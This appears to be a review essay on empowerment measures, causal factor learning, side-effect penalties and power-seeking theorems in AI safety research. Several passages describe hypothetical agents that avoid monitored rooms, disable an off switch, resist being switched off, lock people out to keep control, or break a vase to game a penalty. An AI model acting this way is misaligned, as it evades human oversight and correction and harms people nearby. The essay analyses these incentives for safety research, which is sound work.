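| Observation, where every combination of the factors' values is possible | Order, scale and shift |
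| Interventions that fix each factor in turn | Order, scale and shift |
| Interventions that only make a factor's range independent of certain others | Mixing within groups of factors, plus a shift |

The second row requires no interventions, but it is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues because it relies on other assumptions. The polynomial assumption rules out all but linear mixing of the factors, and the assumption that every combination of factor values is possible rules out linear mixing too. If x and y can take any values from 0 to 1 in any combination, the possible pairs of x and y fill a square, while the possible pairs of x + y and x − y fill a diamond. Some combinations of the sum and difference are therefore impossible, since a sum of 2 requires a difference of 0. The factors can still be correlated, as long as every combination of their values is possible.

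Ahuja and colleagues illustrate the last row with two balls in a box, where the position of the first limits where the second can go. An intervention can weaken this influence without removing it. If the second ball can then be anywhere in the box, its range no longer depends on the first, even though the two positions may still be correlated.

The researchers tested the theory on simulated data with six or ten factors. They scored the results by matching each learned feature to a true factor and averaging the correlations, with 100 as a perfect score. When the images were polynomials, the scores rose from between 60 and 80 to between 95 and 100 after the program used the interventions.

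Pictures of two balls were harder, because the function that draws them isn't a polynomial. The researchers prove that a program can still approximately recover each factor, up to a reversible relabelling of its values, if there are enough interventions on each one. Scores rose from between 33 and 43 with one intervention per factor to between 77 and 88 with five, and did not improve from seven to nine.

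The lever example shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. If the platforms start level and only the lever moves them, their heights lie on the line x = y, so the factors don't fill a region and the theorem doesn't apply. If somebody instead bolts the platforms together at the same height, x − y stays at 0 while x + y varies, and the program would return x − y as a factor. This is correct under the theorem, because the sum and difference satisfy its assumptions as well as the heights do. The theorem identifies whatever quantities the interventions fix, so it cannot show that those quantities are the world's real parts.

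Finding the factors also doesn't establish which of them affect each other. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* treats these as separate steps and shows that a program can sometimes learn the causal connections between hidden factors without learning the factors' distributions.

### Measuring influence over each object

If somebody has already divided the world into objects, it is possible to measure in bits how much an agent can influence each one. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, define *causal action influence* for object j in state s as:

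Cʲ(s) = I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s) = E[ D( p(s′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ p(s′ⱼ | s) ) ]

S′ⱼ is the object's next state, A is a single action that the agent picks uniformly at random, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The measure is high when knowing the action greatly improves the prediction of the object's next state, and 0 when knowing the action doesn't improve it.

For example, suppose a robot arm has four movements, one of which pushes a cup to the right if the cup is within reach. If the cup is within reach and the arm picks each movement equally often, the cup moves a quarter of the time, so the arm has about 0.81 bits of influence over it. If the cup is out of reach, the influence is 0. One-step empowerment over a cup within reach would be 1 bit, because the arm could choose to push half the time. Seitzer and colleagues describe their measure as a lower bound on empowerment that is easier to calculate.

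The measure describes the agent's situation rather than the action it takes. An arm that moves away from a cup within reach still counts as having influence over the cup, because another movement would have pushed it.

To estimate the measure, the researchers trained a neural network to predict, for each action, a bell curve over an object's next position. They sampled several actions and calculated how far each prediction differed from the average prediction. They tested whether this could detect when a simulated robot arm could move an object. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, their method scored 0.97, while a rule based on physical contact scored 0.79. The correct answers were based on an estimate of how far the arm could move in one step, rather than the simulator's exact physics.

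The researchers also used the measure in training, for instance by rewarding the robot for reaching situations where it had influence. They report that this and other uses greatly reduced the experience the robot needed to learn to handle objects.

Adding up the influence over each object can exaggerate the agent's control. Suppose a lever moves two platforms together, and a robot can either pull it or wait. The robot has 1 bit of influence over each platform, which adds up to 2 bits, but its empowerment is only 1 bit because there are only two possible outcomes. The sum also doesn't show that the platforms always move together. And someone has to divide the world into objects first, which Bengio and colleagues wanted the agent to learn to do itself.

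### Using empowerment to learn what affects what

In *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) use empowerment to help an agent learn which variables affect each other. Their method, Empowerment through Causal Learning, records these connections in a *causal mask*, a table of ones and zeros. In the warehouse, the entry for the lever and each platform's height would be 1, and the entry for the two platforms' heights would be 0.

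The method has three stages:

1. Train a model that predicts the next state from all the variables, and use it to learn the mask.
2. Explore, update the mask with the new data, and repeat.
3. Use the resulting model to learn particular tasks, with a bonus for visiting states that the masked model predicts poorly.

For the exploration in stage 2, the agent tries to maximise the difference between its empowerment according to the masked model and according to the full model:

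max E[ Emp(s | M) − Emp(s) ]

M is the mask. When Cao and colleagues write out the two terms, they get a difference in entropies plus the average divergence between the two models' predictions:

H(s′ | s; M) − H(s′ | s) + E[ D( p(s′ | s, a; M) ‖ p(s′ | s, a) ) ]

For simplicity, the exploration policy is trained on only the last term, so the agent looks for actions whose results the two models predict differently. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in the mask, but such actions don't necessarily give the agent more control, so the results are only indirect evidence that seeking empowerment improves causal learning.

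The researchers tested the method in simulated chemistry tasks, where the agent had to discover how a set of items affected each other. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if the method finds every real connection and no false ones. In the hardest task, the method scored 0.97, compared with 0.94 for an earlier method that used the same technique for detecting connections. With a different detection technique, the scores were 0.93 and 0.85. In the easier tasks, most methods already scored close to 1.

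The gain in the hardest task came mostly from finding more of the real connections. Each result averages only four runs. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate the different kinds of behaviour an agent could carry out, and that it assumes the environment's rules stay the same. The mask connects variables that the program already has, so the agent didn't need to discover them in these tasks.

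### Gopnik's argument that learning and control support each other

In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues more generally that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that gaining empowerment leads to a more accurate causal model, even if only an implicit one.

The argument relies on the *interventionist* account of causation, in which X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. Empowerment is high when varying an action reliably varies the outcome, so an agent that seeks it will look for the same relations as an experimenter. Random noise, such as static on a television, can distract an agent that seeks novelty but not one that seeks empowerment, because no action affects the noise.

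Gopnik also suggests that there may be no single causal structure that exists independently of agents, as the three-dimensional layout of space does. Many different relations, from colliding billiard balls to people's beliefs and desires, can support interventions. People can even create causal relations, as when an engineer connects a pedal to a car's engine.

Gopnik also accepts interventions that nobody can carry out. For example, the moon causes the tides because moving the moon would change them. By the same standard, x + y is not as good a cause as x, even for a robot that has only the lever. The platforms are still separate causes, because stopping one motor would leave the other running.

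The lever is also a problem for the claim that empowerment leads to accurate models, because the robot can learn to use its lever fully while still believing that there is one platform mechanism. A robot can also gain empowerment without learning anything. If it moves from the corner of a grid to the middle, it can reach more cells in a fixed number of steps, even if it already knew the whole map.

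Learning increases empowerment in some cases, as with the lamp whose wires may be crossed, but learning what causes the tides gives nobody control over them. "Necessarily" is therefore too strong for empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, where the agent's body and surroundings determine the capacity once the starting state is known.

Yiu, Allen and colleagues, including Gopnik, repeat the claim in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), but acknowledge that existing mathematics doesn't fully capture it. Standard causal models treat interventions as coming from outside, although in practice an experimenter's model determines which experiment to try. Reinforcement learning usually treats empowerment as a property of states, and an agent's own model of the world isn't normally part of the state. The researchers call for a formal connection between the two.

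### Experiments with children and adults

People show signs of valuing control from infancy. In studies from the 1970s, researchers tied a ribbon between a baby's foot and a mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to move it, and in similar experiments they kept going even when they barely looked at the result. They also smiled when their actions had a consistent effect, but not when the same effect happened whatever they did. In a more recent experiment, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, which is a good way to test whether the kicks matter but produces less movement than constant kicking.

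Yiu and colleagues tested 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults with three imaginary machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. One always produced the same size of star, another produced a random size, and the third produced a star whose size matched the slot's. If the slot is the action and the star's size is the outcome, empowerment is 0 bits for the first two machines and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for the third.

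After watching 27 demonstrations, the participants had to make things they had not seen the machines make. One was an extra-small star, which they could try to make using a new extra-small slot on any machine. The third machine was chosen by 46% of children and 81% of adults, compared with 33% expected by chance. Many also applied the pattern to brightness. To make a dim light bulb, 48% of children and 69% of adults chose a suitable slot, compared with 17% expected by chance.

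The researchers also asked participants which machine they would keep. For making new things at work, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the third machine. For play, 59% of adults chose it, but only 31% of children did, about the share expected if children had no preference.

A further experiment with 66 children and 60 adults addressed the problem of separating factors more directly. On one machine, the slot determined the star's size while its brightness was random, and on the other this was reversed. This time the participants tried the machines themselves. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. For making things brighter, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the one that controlled brightness.

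The experiments show that children and adults can recognise which features an action controls and use this knowledge in new situations. They are weaker evidence that people seek empowerment for its own sake. Most of the tasks required a particular result, so anyone who wanted to succeed would choose the machine that could reliably produce it. During play, the children had no such goal and showed no clear preference. The researchers also didn't test whether people who gain more control go on to form more accurate causal models, which is half of Gopnik's claim.

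### Bengio's later separation of understanding from goals

Yoshua Bengio's more recent Scientist AI programme aims to separate understanding from the pursuit of goals. The intended system would explain observations and answer questions about the world, with honest estimates of its uncertainty, but have no goals of its own. In 2017, he and his colleagues instead wanted to separate the features inside a representation, and their method needed an agent that acted on the world to find them. Achieving one separation doesn't guarantee the other. An agent could represent the lamp and the door with completely separate features and still pursue harmful goals, while a system without goals could give accurate answers using features that mix the two objects.

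## What bits of control and lists of factors leave out

In the everyday sense, a person who can shut down a power station has more influence than one who can choose among fifty colours of ink. Neither empowerment nor selectivity measures consequences, which became a problem when safety researchers considered using empowerment to prevent damage.

### Penalising empowerment

Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment as a way to discourage side effects without listing every possible accident in advance. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, while one with a key has more because it can soon be outside. With a penalty on empowerment, the agent would have a reason to leave the key alone unless its task required it. One way to write the reward at each step is:

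r(s, a) − β Eₙ(s′)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the state after the action, and β is the penalty's weight. Amodei and colleagues gave three counterexamples to show that this penalty would not work as it stood.

In the first example, an agent can choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses. It has only two options, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit, the same limit as for a lamp switch. The researchers explain that empowerment measures the precision of an agent's control more than its total impact.

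In the second, a bystander writes down everything the agent does. Suppose the robot on the grid has a horizon of five steps, which gives it 5.93 bits in the open and 4.39 bits in a corner. If its sensor also shows the bystander's notebook, each of the 3,125 action sequences leads to a different reading. The robot then has 11.61 bits in both places, the most that five actions and five steps allow, even though the notebook is the only extra thing it affects. The penalty therefore gives it no reason to prefer one place to another. If the bystander watches only one room, the penalty gives the robot a reason to avoid that room, which is a bad incentive for a machine that people want to monitor.

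The third counterexample is a robot that works for ten steps near a vase it could break. Suppose the only outcomes that count are whether the vase is whole or broken. With a horizon of one step, the robot has 1 bit of empowerment while the vase is whole and 0 bits once it is broken. If β is 1, the robot loses 10 points over the ten steps by leaving the vase alone and loses none by breaking it immediately. The robot therefore breaks the vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

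The idea of minimising empowerment also came up in a short 2017 post on an AI safety forum, which its author described as off the cuff. The author had noticed DeepMind's papers on maximising empowerment, and suggested that minimising it might keep an agent with a task from pursuing intermediate goals that have large effects. One commenter pointed out that Amodei and colleagues had already discussed this. Another expected the penalty to interfere with the task, since an agent usually needs to have a large effect on some part of the world to complete it, and suggested minimising empowerment over most dimensions of the outcome, but not all.

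A penalty like that requires a list of dimensions, which causal disentangling could provide. If a robot that has to open a door represents the door and a lamp as separate features, the penalty can apply only to its control over the lamp. If its features are instead the sum and difference of the door and lamp states, opening the door changes both features, so penalizing control over either one interferes with the task. Even with separate features, someone has to decide which ones the task requires.

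### A button and a keypad

Suppose a robot can enter one of two rooms. The first contains a button that cuts the power to a million houses. The second contains a pad with eight keys and a clerk who records which key the robot pressed in a logbook that nobody reads. The robot's encoder has one feature for the power supply and another for the latest logbook entry.

| | Button | Keypad |
|---|---|---|
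| Outcomes the robot can choose between | 2 | 8 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Selectivity for the feature it changes | 1 | 1 |
| Houses that can lose power | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The keypad gives the robot three times as much empowerment as the button, but the two score equally on selectivity because each action changes one feature without changing the other.

Neither formula has a term for the size or importance of an effect. In a deterministic world, empowerment depends only on the number of reachable states, a result that *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates. A state with a million dark houses and a state with a 5 in the logbook each add one to that number. Selectivity is the share of a change that falls on one feature, so a change confined to that feature scores 1, whatever its size.

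A more detailed list of features doesn't solve the problem. If each house has its own feature, pressing the button changes a million features equally, and the selectivity for each is one millionth, so the most far-reaching action gets almost the lowest possible score. The robot's empowerment remains 1 bit, because all the houses lose power together. A control board with a separate switch for each house would give it a million bits, so a robot penalized for empowerment would prefer the button, even though the worst it could do with either is the same blackout.

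Seitzer and colleagues' measure of influence over a single object comes closer. If the robot presses the button half the time, it has 1 bit of influence over each house, which adds up to a million bits. The sum overstates the robot's control, as it did for the two platforms. It reflects how many things the action affects, but not how much they matter. If the clerk's entry appeared in a million copies of the logbook, the keypad would score three million bits.

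### Sensors and resolution

The numbers for the button and the keypad also depend on what the robot's sensor shows. If it shows only the robot's room, the robot has 0 bits of empowerment over the power supply, because the houses are out of sight. The keypad still gives it 3 bits if the logbook is in view. This is a serious weakness in a safety measure, because a machine could do much of its damage outside its own view. Measuring influence over the whole state avoids this, but someone then has to decide what the state includes.

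Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which may count as staying the same or as constantly changing, depending on how a program represents it. They were discussing penalties for changing the environment, but the problem also affects empowerment. Suppose a robot has to switch off a fan at one of eight moments. If the state records only whether the fan is on, all eight choices have the same result, and the robot has 0 bits of empowerment. If the state also records where the blades come to rest, and each choice leaves them at a different angle, the robot has 3 bits.

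At a fine enough resolution, almost every action has a distinct result. Arbital's *Low impact* explains why this is a problem for a penalty based on how much an action affects. In a sufficiently detailed causal model, every action affects every quark in its future light cone, meaning everywhere a signal from it could reach. The penalty is then the same for all actions and has no effect on which one the system chooses. *Low impact* adds that a system might behave well in training, while its model of the world is coarse, and become unsafe later when it adopts a finer one.

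Empowerment has the same problem, because a detailed enough description of a room works like the bystander's notebook. Each sequence of actions leaves slightly different scuffs on the floor and currents in the air, so if the state includes them all, the robot has nearly maximal empowerment everywhere. Jung and colleagues avoided this by adding noise to their simulations, but the amount of noise then determines which differences count. For example, a robot that can push a trolley to any of eight positions has 3 bits if its sensor distinguishes all eight, but 1 bit if the sensor shows only which half of the room the trolley is in.

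Selectivity depends on the scale of the features. When the robot pulls the cord that turns on the lamp and opens the door, each feature changes by 1, so each has a selectivity of 1/2. If the door's feature is instead its angle in degrees, and the door opens to 90 degrees, the lamp's selectivity falls to 1/91 and the door's rises to 90/91. The cord then looks like an almost perfect control for the door alone, though its effects are the same as before.

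### The horizon

Empowerment can also leave out an agent's influence when the effects come after the horizon ends. If opening a valve floods a basement after an hour, a robot with a horizon of ten minutes has no empowerment over the flood. A longer horizon would include the flood, but it doesn't always make the measure more reliable.

*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) gives an example in which an agent's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. A shuttle with three stations in a row has this property if it must move to a neighbouring station at every step. From the middle it can go to either end, but from either end it can only go back to the middle.

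If the shuttle starts in the middle, it can be at either end after one step, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After two steps it is always back in the middle, so its empowerment is 0 bits. This pattern repeats for as long as the shuttle runs, and a shuttle that starts at an end has the reverse pattern.

| Horizon | Starting in the middle | Starting at an end |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, ... | 1 bit | 0 bits |
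| 2, 4, 6, ... | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The middle has the highest empowerment with a horizon of 99 steps and the lowest with a horizon of 100. Letting the horizon grow without limit doesn't spare us from choosing one, because the values keep alternating and never converge.

If the shuttle can wait at a station, the alternation stops. After two or more steps it can be at any of the three stations, wherever it started, so every station has an empowerment of 1.58 bits and the measure can't distinguish them. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) suggests combining many horizons to deal with this kind of problem. Its *discounted empowerment* sums the empowerment at each horizon, giving less weight to longer ones.

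Discounting ranks the middle above the ends for the shuttle that must keep moving. If horizon n has a weight of 0.9ⁿ and n has no upper limit, the total is 4.74 for the middle and 4.26 for an end. But someone still has to choose the weights, and Turner argues that adding up horizons misses another aspect of control.

Suppose a train passenger stops for lunch in either Northtown or Southtown, then travels on to either Easton or Weston. On one network, trains run from both lunch stops to both destinations. On the other, Northtown connects only to Easton and Southtown only to Weston. On either network, the passenger can choose between two places after the first step and two after the second, which is 1 bit at each horizon. Any weighted sum of these values is therefore the same for both networks. But a passenger who wants lunch in Northtown and then a night in Weston can have both only on the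 first network.

Turner's alternative, average-goal power, is higher on the first network because it averages how well an optimal agent could do over many possible reward functions. He later suggested that empowerment could also handle such cases if it counted whole paths instead of final states. The first network has four possible paths, or 2 bits, and the second has two, or 1 bit. But a path can also record trivial choices, as the notebook does. On the open grid, the 25 two-step action sequences produce 25 different paths, so the robot would have 4.64 bits instead of 3.70, and some of the difference comes from taking different routes to the same cell.

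### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a way to penalize side effects without creating bad incentives. They divided the problem into choosing a *baseline* to compare the current state with and choosing how to measure the difference.

The obvious baseline, the state in which the agent started, can give the agent a reason to interfere with events it didn't cause. In the researchers' simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer restore the starting state, so it has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Using the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose its task is to rescue a vase that will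 otherwise fall off the belt and break. After collecting the reward, the agent has a reason to put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted. The researchers therefore preferred to compare each action with doing nothing at that step alone, so that the agent is penalized for an action only once and gains nothing by undoing it.

A simple way to measure the difference is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This penalty, which the researchers call unreachability, reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so it is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. They proposed *relative reachability* instead:

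d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state and s′ is the baseline. The sum runs over every state x in the set S of all states, and |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version for a deterministic world, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. The formula therefore gives the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. Newly reachable states don't offset the loss.

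Suppose a room has three vases, and the agent can break them but not repair them. While all three are intact, the agent can reach all eight possible states. Each vase it breaks halves the number of states it can still reach. The table compares three possible penalties, assuming a horizon long enough for the agent to break every vase.

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Empowerment lost |
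|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 3 bits |

Lost empowerment does well here because it adds a penalty of 1 bit for each vase the agent breaks, while relative reachability adds a smaller penalty for each additional vase.

Krakovna and colleagues did not base their penalty on empowerment, for two reasons. Maximising empowerment would discourage irreversible damage, but it would also encourage the agent to interfere, for example by keeping the sushi away from the customer. Penalising a loss of empowerment would miss cases where the agent destroys one option and creates another, such as replacing the sushi on the belt with a vase.

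Suppose the agent has only one chance to make the swap. If it does nothing, it can later move the sushi or leave it in place. If it makes the swap, it can later do the same with the vase. Either way it has two options, or 1 bit of empowerment, so the penalty for lost empowerment is zero. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5, because it counts the two sushi states as lost out of four states in total. The empowerment penalty is zero because the swap changes which things the agent can influence but not how much influence it has.

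The researchers tested their penalties by training a simple agent in small gridworlds and scoring its behaviour from 0 for the unsafe outcome to 1 for the desired one. In one test, taking the shortest route to the goal meant pushing a box into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck. The agent scored 0 without a penalty or with unreachability, but nearly 1 with relative reachability, whichever baseline they used. In the sushi test, relative reachability scored 0 with the starting state as the baseline and nearly 1 with the other two. The researchers chose the best value of β for each penalty in each environment, so the scores show how each penalty performs when well tuned. They did not test a penalty based on empowerment.

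Relative reachability also fails to reflect importance. Suppose the button cuts the power permanently, and the logbook has room for a single entry in permanent ink. The power can be on or off, and the page can be blank or contain one of eight entries, which makes 18 states. Pressing the button puts 9 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Pressing a key on the pad puts 16 out of reach, for a larger penalty of 0.89, even though the logbook entry doesn't matter to anyone.

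Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight learned from human feedback. If states with the power on count for 100 times as much as the others, the button's penalty rises to 0.99, above the keypad's 0.89. The penalty reflects importance only through these weights. They also note that the exact calculation takes too much computation for anything more complex than a gridworld, and that doing nothing can be a poor baseline. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself.

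*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes an alternative called attainable utility preservation, which rewards an agent for doing its task and penalises it for any increase or decrease in its ability to achieve a range of other goals.

A test by Krakovna and colleagues suggests why gains might matter. The agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With inaction as the baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for both gains and losses left it alone. The researchers point out that penalising gains can also prevent an agent from making improvements that people want.

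Turner found that even randomly generated goals made agents more cautious in small simulated worlds. But with random goals, an agent's ability to leave a particular entry in a logbook can count as much as its ability to keep the lights on. Someone has to choose goals that reflect what people care about, much as someone has to choose the weights for relative reachability.

### Comparing states of the same system

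Empowerment can still be useful for comparing states of a single system, even if its values mean little across systems. If the agent's body, sensor, resolution and horizon stay the same, a difference in empowerment between two states must come from the states themselves. A robot in the corner of a grid has fewer places to go than one in the open, and a fallen bicycle is harder to control than an upright one. Despite their counterexamples, Amodei and colleagues thought empowerment showed that simple measures can capture very general notions of influence.

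*Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* relies on comparisons of this kind, but reverses the sign of Amodei and colleagues' penalty. It proposes penalising a robot for moving into states of low empowerment, on the grounds that losing control is a warning of danger. For instance, a robot that is about to fall over is about to lose most of its options. The paper predicts that a larger penalty will reduce safety violations and slow learning, but gives no measurements. The signs differ because Amodei and colleagues were worried about what a machine might do to its surroundings, while this penalty mainly guards against the machine losing control of itself.

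Some problems remain even within a single system. In the three-station shuttle, adding one step to the horizon reverses the ranking of the stations. The robot that can choose between the button and the keypad would, if penalized for its empowerment, avoid the room with the keypad, where it has 3 bits, and wait in the room with the button, where it has 1. The comparison between the corner and the open floor works better because the outcomes in both places are of the same kind and matter about equally.

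## Why an agent's own empowerment is a poor thing to maximise

Suppose a robot is in a dark room with a candle and one match. While the candle is unlit, the robot can decide whether it will be burning at the next step, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. It cannot put the candle out, so once it lights the candle it has 0 bits. A robot that maximises its one-step empowerment will leave the candle unlit and stay in the dark.

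Rewarding an agent for empowerment gives it a reason never to use an option, whereas in the vase problem a penalty on empowerment gave a robot a reason to destroy one. The objective also favours control over the agent's surroundings and the people in them, makes power an end in itself, and can reward control that doesn't matter.

### An objective without a task

Klyubin and colleagues offered empowerment as guidance for an agent without a definite plan. Sometimes it leads to what a designer would have wanted anyway, as when Jung and colleagues' agent balanced the pole. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, accept that the state with the highest empowerment is often not the one the agent is supposed to reach. They therefore look for the most empowerment an agent can have while still doing well at a task:

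Ē(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), over distributions p(a) with E[Q(s, A)] ≥ Q₀

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the action sequence a and then does the task as well as possible. Q₀ is the lowest average of Q(s, a) the designer will accept. Without that minimum, this is the ordinary definition of empowerment.

For example, a robot might be able to reach four rooms. Two are on the way to its goal and have an expected total of −5 points each, while the other two are out of the way and have −7 each. If the robot chooses all four equally often, it averages −6.

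| Lowest acceptable average | Best way to choose | Goal-directed empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | All four rooms equally often | 2 bits |
| −5.5 | A room on the way three times in four | 1.81 bits |
| −5 | Only the two rooms on the way | 1 bit |

The calculation is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, except that it adds μQ(s, a) to each sequence's score before exponentiating it. When μ is 0, the result is ordinary empowerment, and a larger μ gives the task more weight.

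A high score still doesn't make the robot go to its goal, because the score measures how many good options the robot has. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore added a rule that chooses actions by combining the immediate reward with the expected task reward and the information from the next state. They first tried to recalculate the task values to match the resulting behaviour, but the calculation kept oscillating.

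Tests of the rule used small grid worlds where the agent lost a point for each step until it reached its goal. In one world, the average two-step empowerment was 1.93 bits when the agent ignored the goal, and it fell towards 0 as μ grew. In another, the shortest route went through a narrow tunnel. With μ at 0.03 the agent stopped at the entrance, at 0.04 it stopped one cell inside, and at 0.17 it went through and reached the goal.

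Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that such caution can help when goals change. They moved the goal to a random place after five to eight steps and compared an agent that had taken the shortest route with one that had taken a longer, more open route. Over 10,000 simulations, the second agent did no worse and perhaps slightly better. But they counted rewards only after the goal moved, so the comparison leaves out any reward the second agent had already lost by taking the longer route.

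In another test with two possible goals, the agent stayed on a path that led towards both as long as it could. It then chose between a route with an extra penalty and one where its movements were less reliable. With a lower μ, it accepted the penalty to keep control.

These results show that empowerment can be combined with tasks, but the task has to provide the reason for using an option. Someone still has to write a reward for the task and choose μ. If μ is too low, the agent stops short of its goal, much as the robot keeps its match.

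### Agents that rebuild their environment

An agent can raise its empowerment by moving somewhere better or by changing its surroundings. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) studied this in a world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. The agent could move, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. Each turn, it compared its twelve possible actions by the empowerment each would lead to over the following 15 steps.

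There are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 actions, so the program tried 1,000 at random and counted the different locations where they ended. Sampling this way underestimates empowerment when some locations are hard to reach. It also makes the agent prefer locations it can reach in several ways, which the researchers saw as an advantage because the agent could still reach them if one route were blocked.

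They put three kinds of agent in the same small world and let each act for 1,000 turns:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the blocks to build staircases.
- An agent that could fly dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it.
- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was. If it had dug a hole, it could not have got out again.

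The third agent's score included the places it could reach by digging, although it never dug. Like the robot with the match, it got credit for options that the objective gave it no reason to use.

The researchers also calculated how much empowerment each world would have given the other agents. The world where the climbing agent had built staircases mostly suited that agent better than the flying one, and the world the flying agent had excavated suited the flying agent better than the climbing one. Neither agent's objective included effects on others, although the climbing agent sometimes improved the flying agent's position by accident.

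In two further experiments, the world contained lava that killed an agent on contact. When a stream of lava divided the world, the agent usually built a bridge across it. When lava spread from one corner, the agent built an island above it, dug a sealed cave or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials of spreading lava. The agent had no penalty for dying, but it avoided death because a dead agent can't influence anything and so has no empowerment. A machine that maximised its own empowerment would have the same reason to avoid being switched off, if its model of the world included that possibility.

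### Other people as noise

Suppose a robot can turn a lamp on or off, but a person in the room also uses it. If the person has a one-in-ten chance of reversing the robot's setting, the robot has about 0.53 bits of control, the same as with the faulty switch. If the chance is one in two, the robot has 0 bits. Locking the person out of the room would restore the full 1 bit.

The robot loses empowerment because the person is unpredictable. If the person always reversed the setting, the robot could allow for it and would lose nothing. An agent that maximises its own empowerment may therefore have a reason to avoid people, shut them out or make them easier to predict. It could also benefit from people who follow its instructions, since they would extend what it can do.

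Salge and colleagues note that, in earlier work, agents that coordinated could raise their overall empowerment, while unpredictable agents lowered the empowerment of those that interacted with them. They suggest that the outcome depends on how well each agent can predict the others and how much the others follow its cues or orders.

In Shah and colleagues' linked pendulums, the stronger agent tended to hold the weaker one down, but only as a side effect. Each agent chose its next action as if the other would do nothing.

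In another test, 99 agents in a flock had the objective of maximising the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved in the opposite direction to the others, which all moved together. The others gave up their own freedom to choose a direction because of their objective, so the test doesn't show that a leader can force a group to do this.

These simulations show only that maximising empowerment can be enough to make an agent build things, protect itself and restrict another agent, without a reward for any of these. The block-world agents had an exact model of a tiny world, and their score depended only on where they could stand, while the pendulum agents' scores depended only on an angle. A more capable system could make longer plans and affect more of the world, which might lead it to seek more control or to cooperate more. We cannot tell from these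 experiments which would happen, or how such a system would treat people.

### Average-goal power and Turner's theorem

Much of the worry about power in AI safety concerns power as a means. Money, for instance, helps with many different aims, so people with different aims have a reason to get some. Researchers call such things *convergent instrumental goals*. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing with average-goal power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the definition as:

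Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the current state. V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from that state onwards, with each step's reward worth γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is between 0 and 1. E is an average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect that reward, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

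Suppose the agent's next move takes it to a state where it will stay forever, and each such state has a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent's average-goal power is then the average of the best reward available.

| States to choose from | Average-goal power | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |

Both measures rise with the number of options here, but only average-goal power depends on how useful those options would be for a range of goals.

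Turner and colleagues' theorem applies when the futures open to an agent from one state include a copy, perhaps after some relabelling, of all those open from another. The first state then has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that if we take any reward function and redistribute its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the results favour the first state as favour the second. They also prove that, under similar conditions, moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be the best action.

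For example, an agent might be able to shut down for good, or to enter a room and leave a lamp permanently on or off. Suppose it cares only about the final result, and the three results are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in one of the six possible orders. Shutting down is best in two of those orders, and staying active by entering the room is best in the other four.

Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents with a strong interest in the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but the theorems do not prove this.

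### Objections to the inference from ordinary goals

Thorstad argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems would try to take power from humanity. An agent may find power useful without pursuing it by every possible means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

He also points out that the theorems concern an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent could seek power in this sense to help people or save whales. We can't conclude that it would disempower humanity without knowing something about its goals, and the argument from power was supposed to work without that knowledge.

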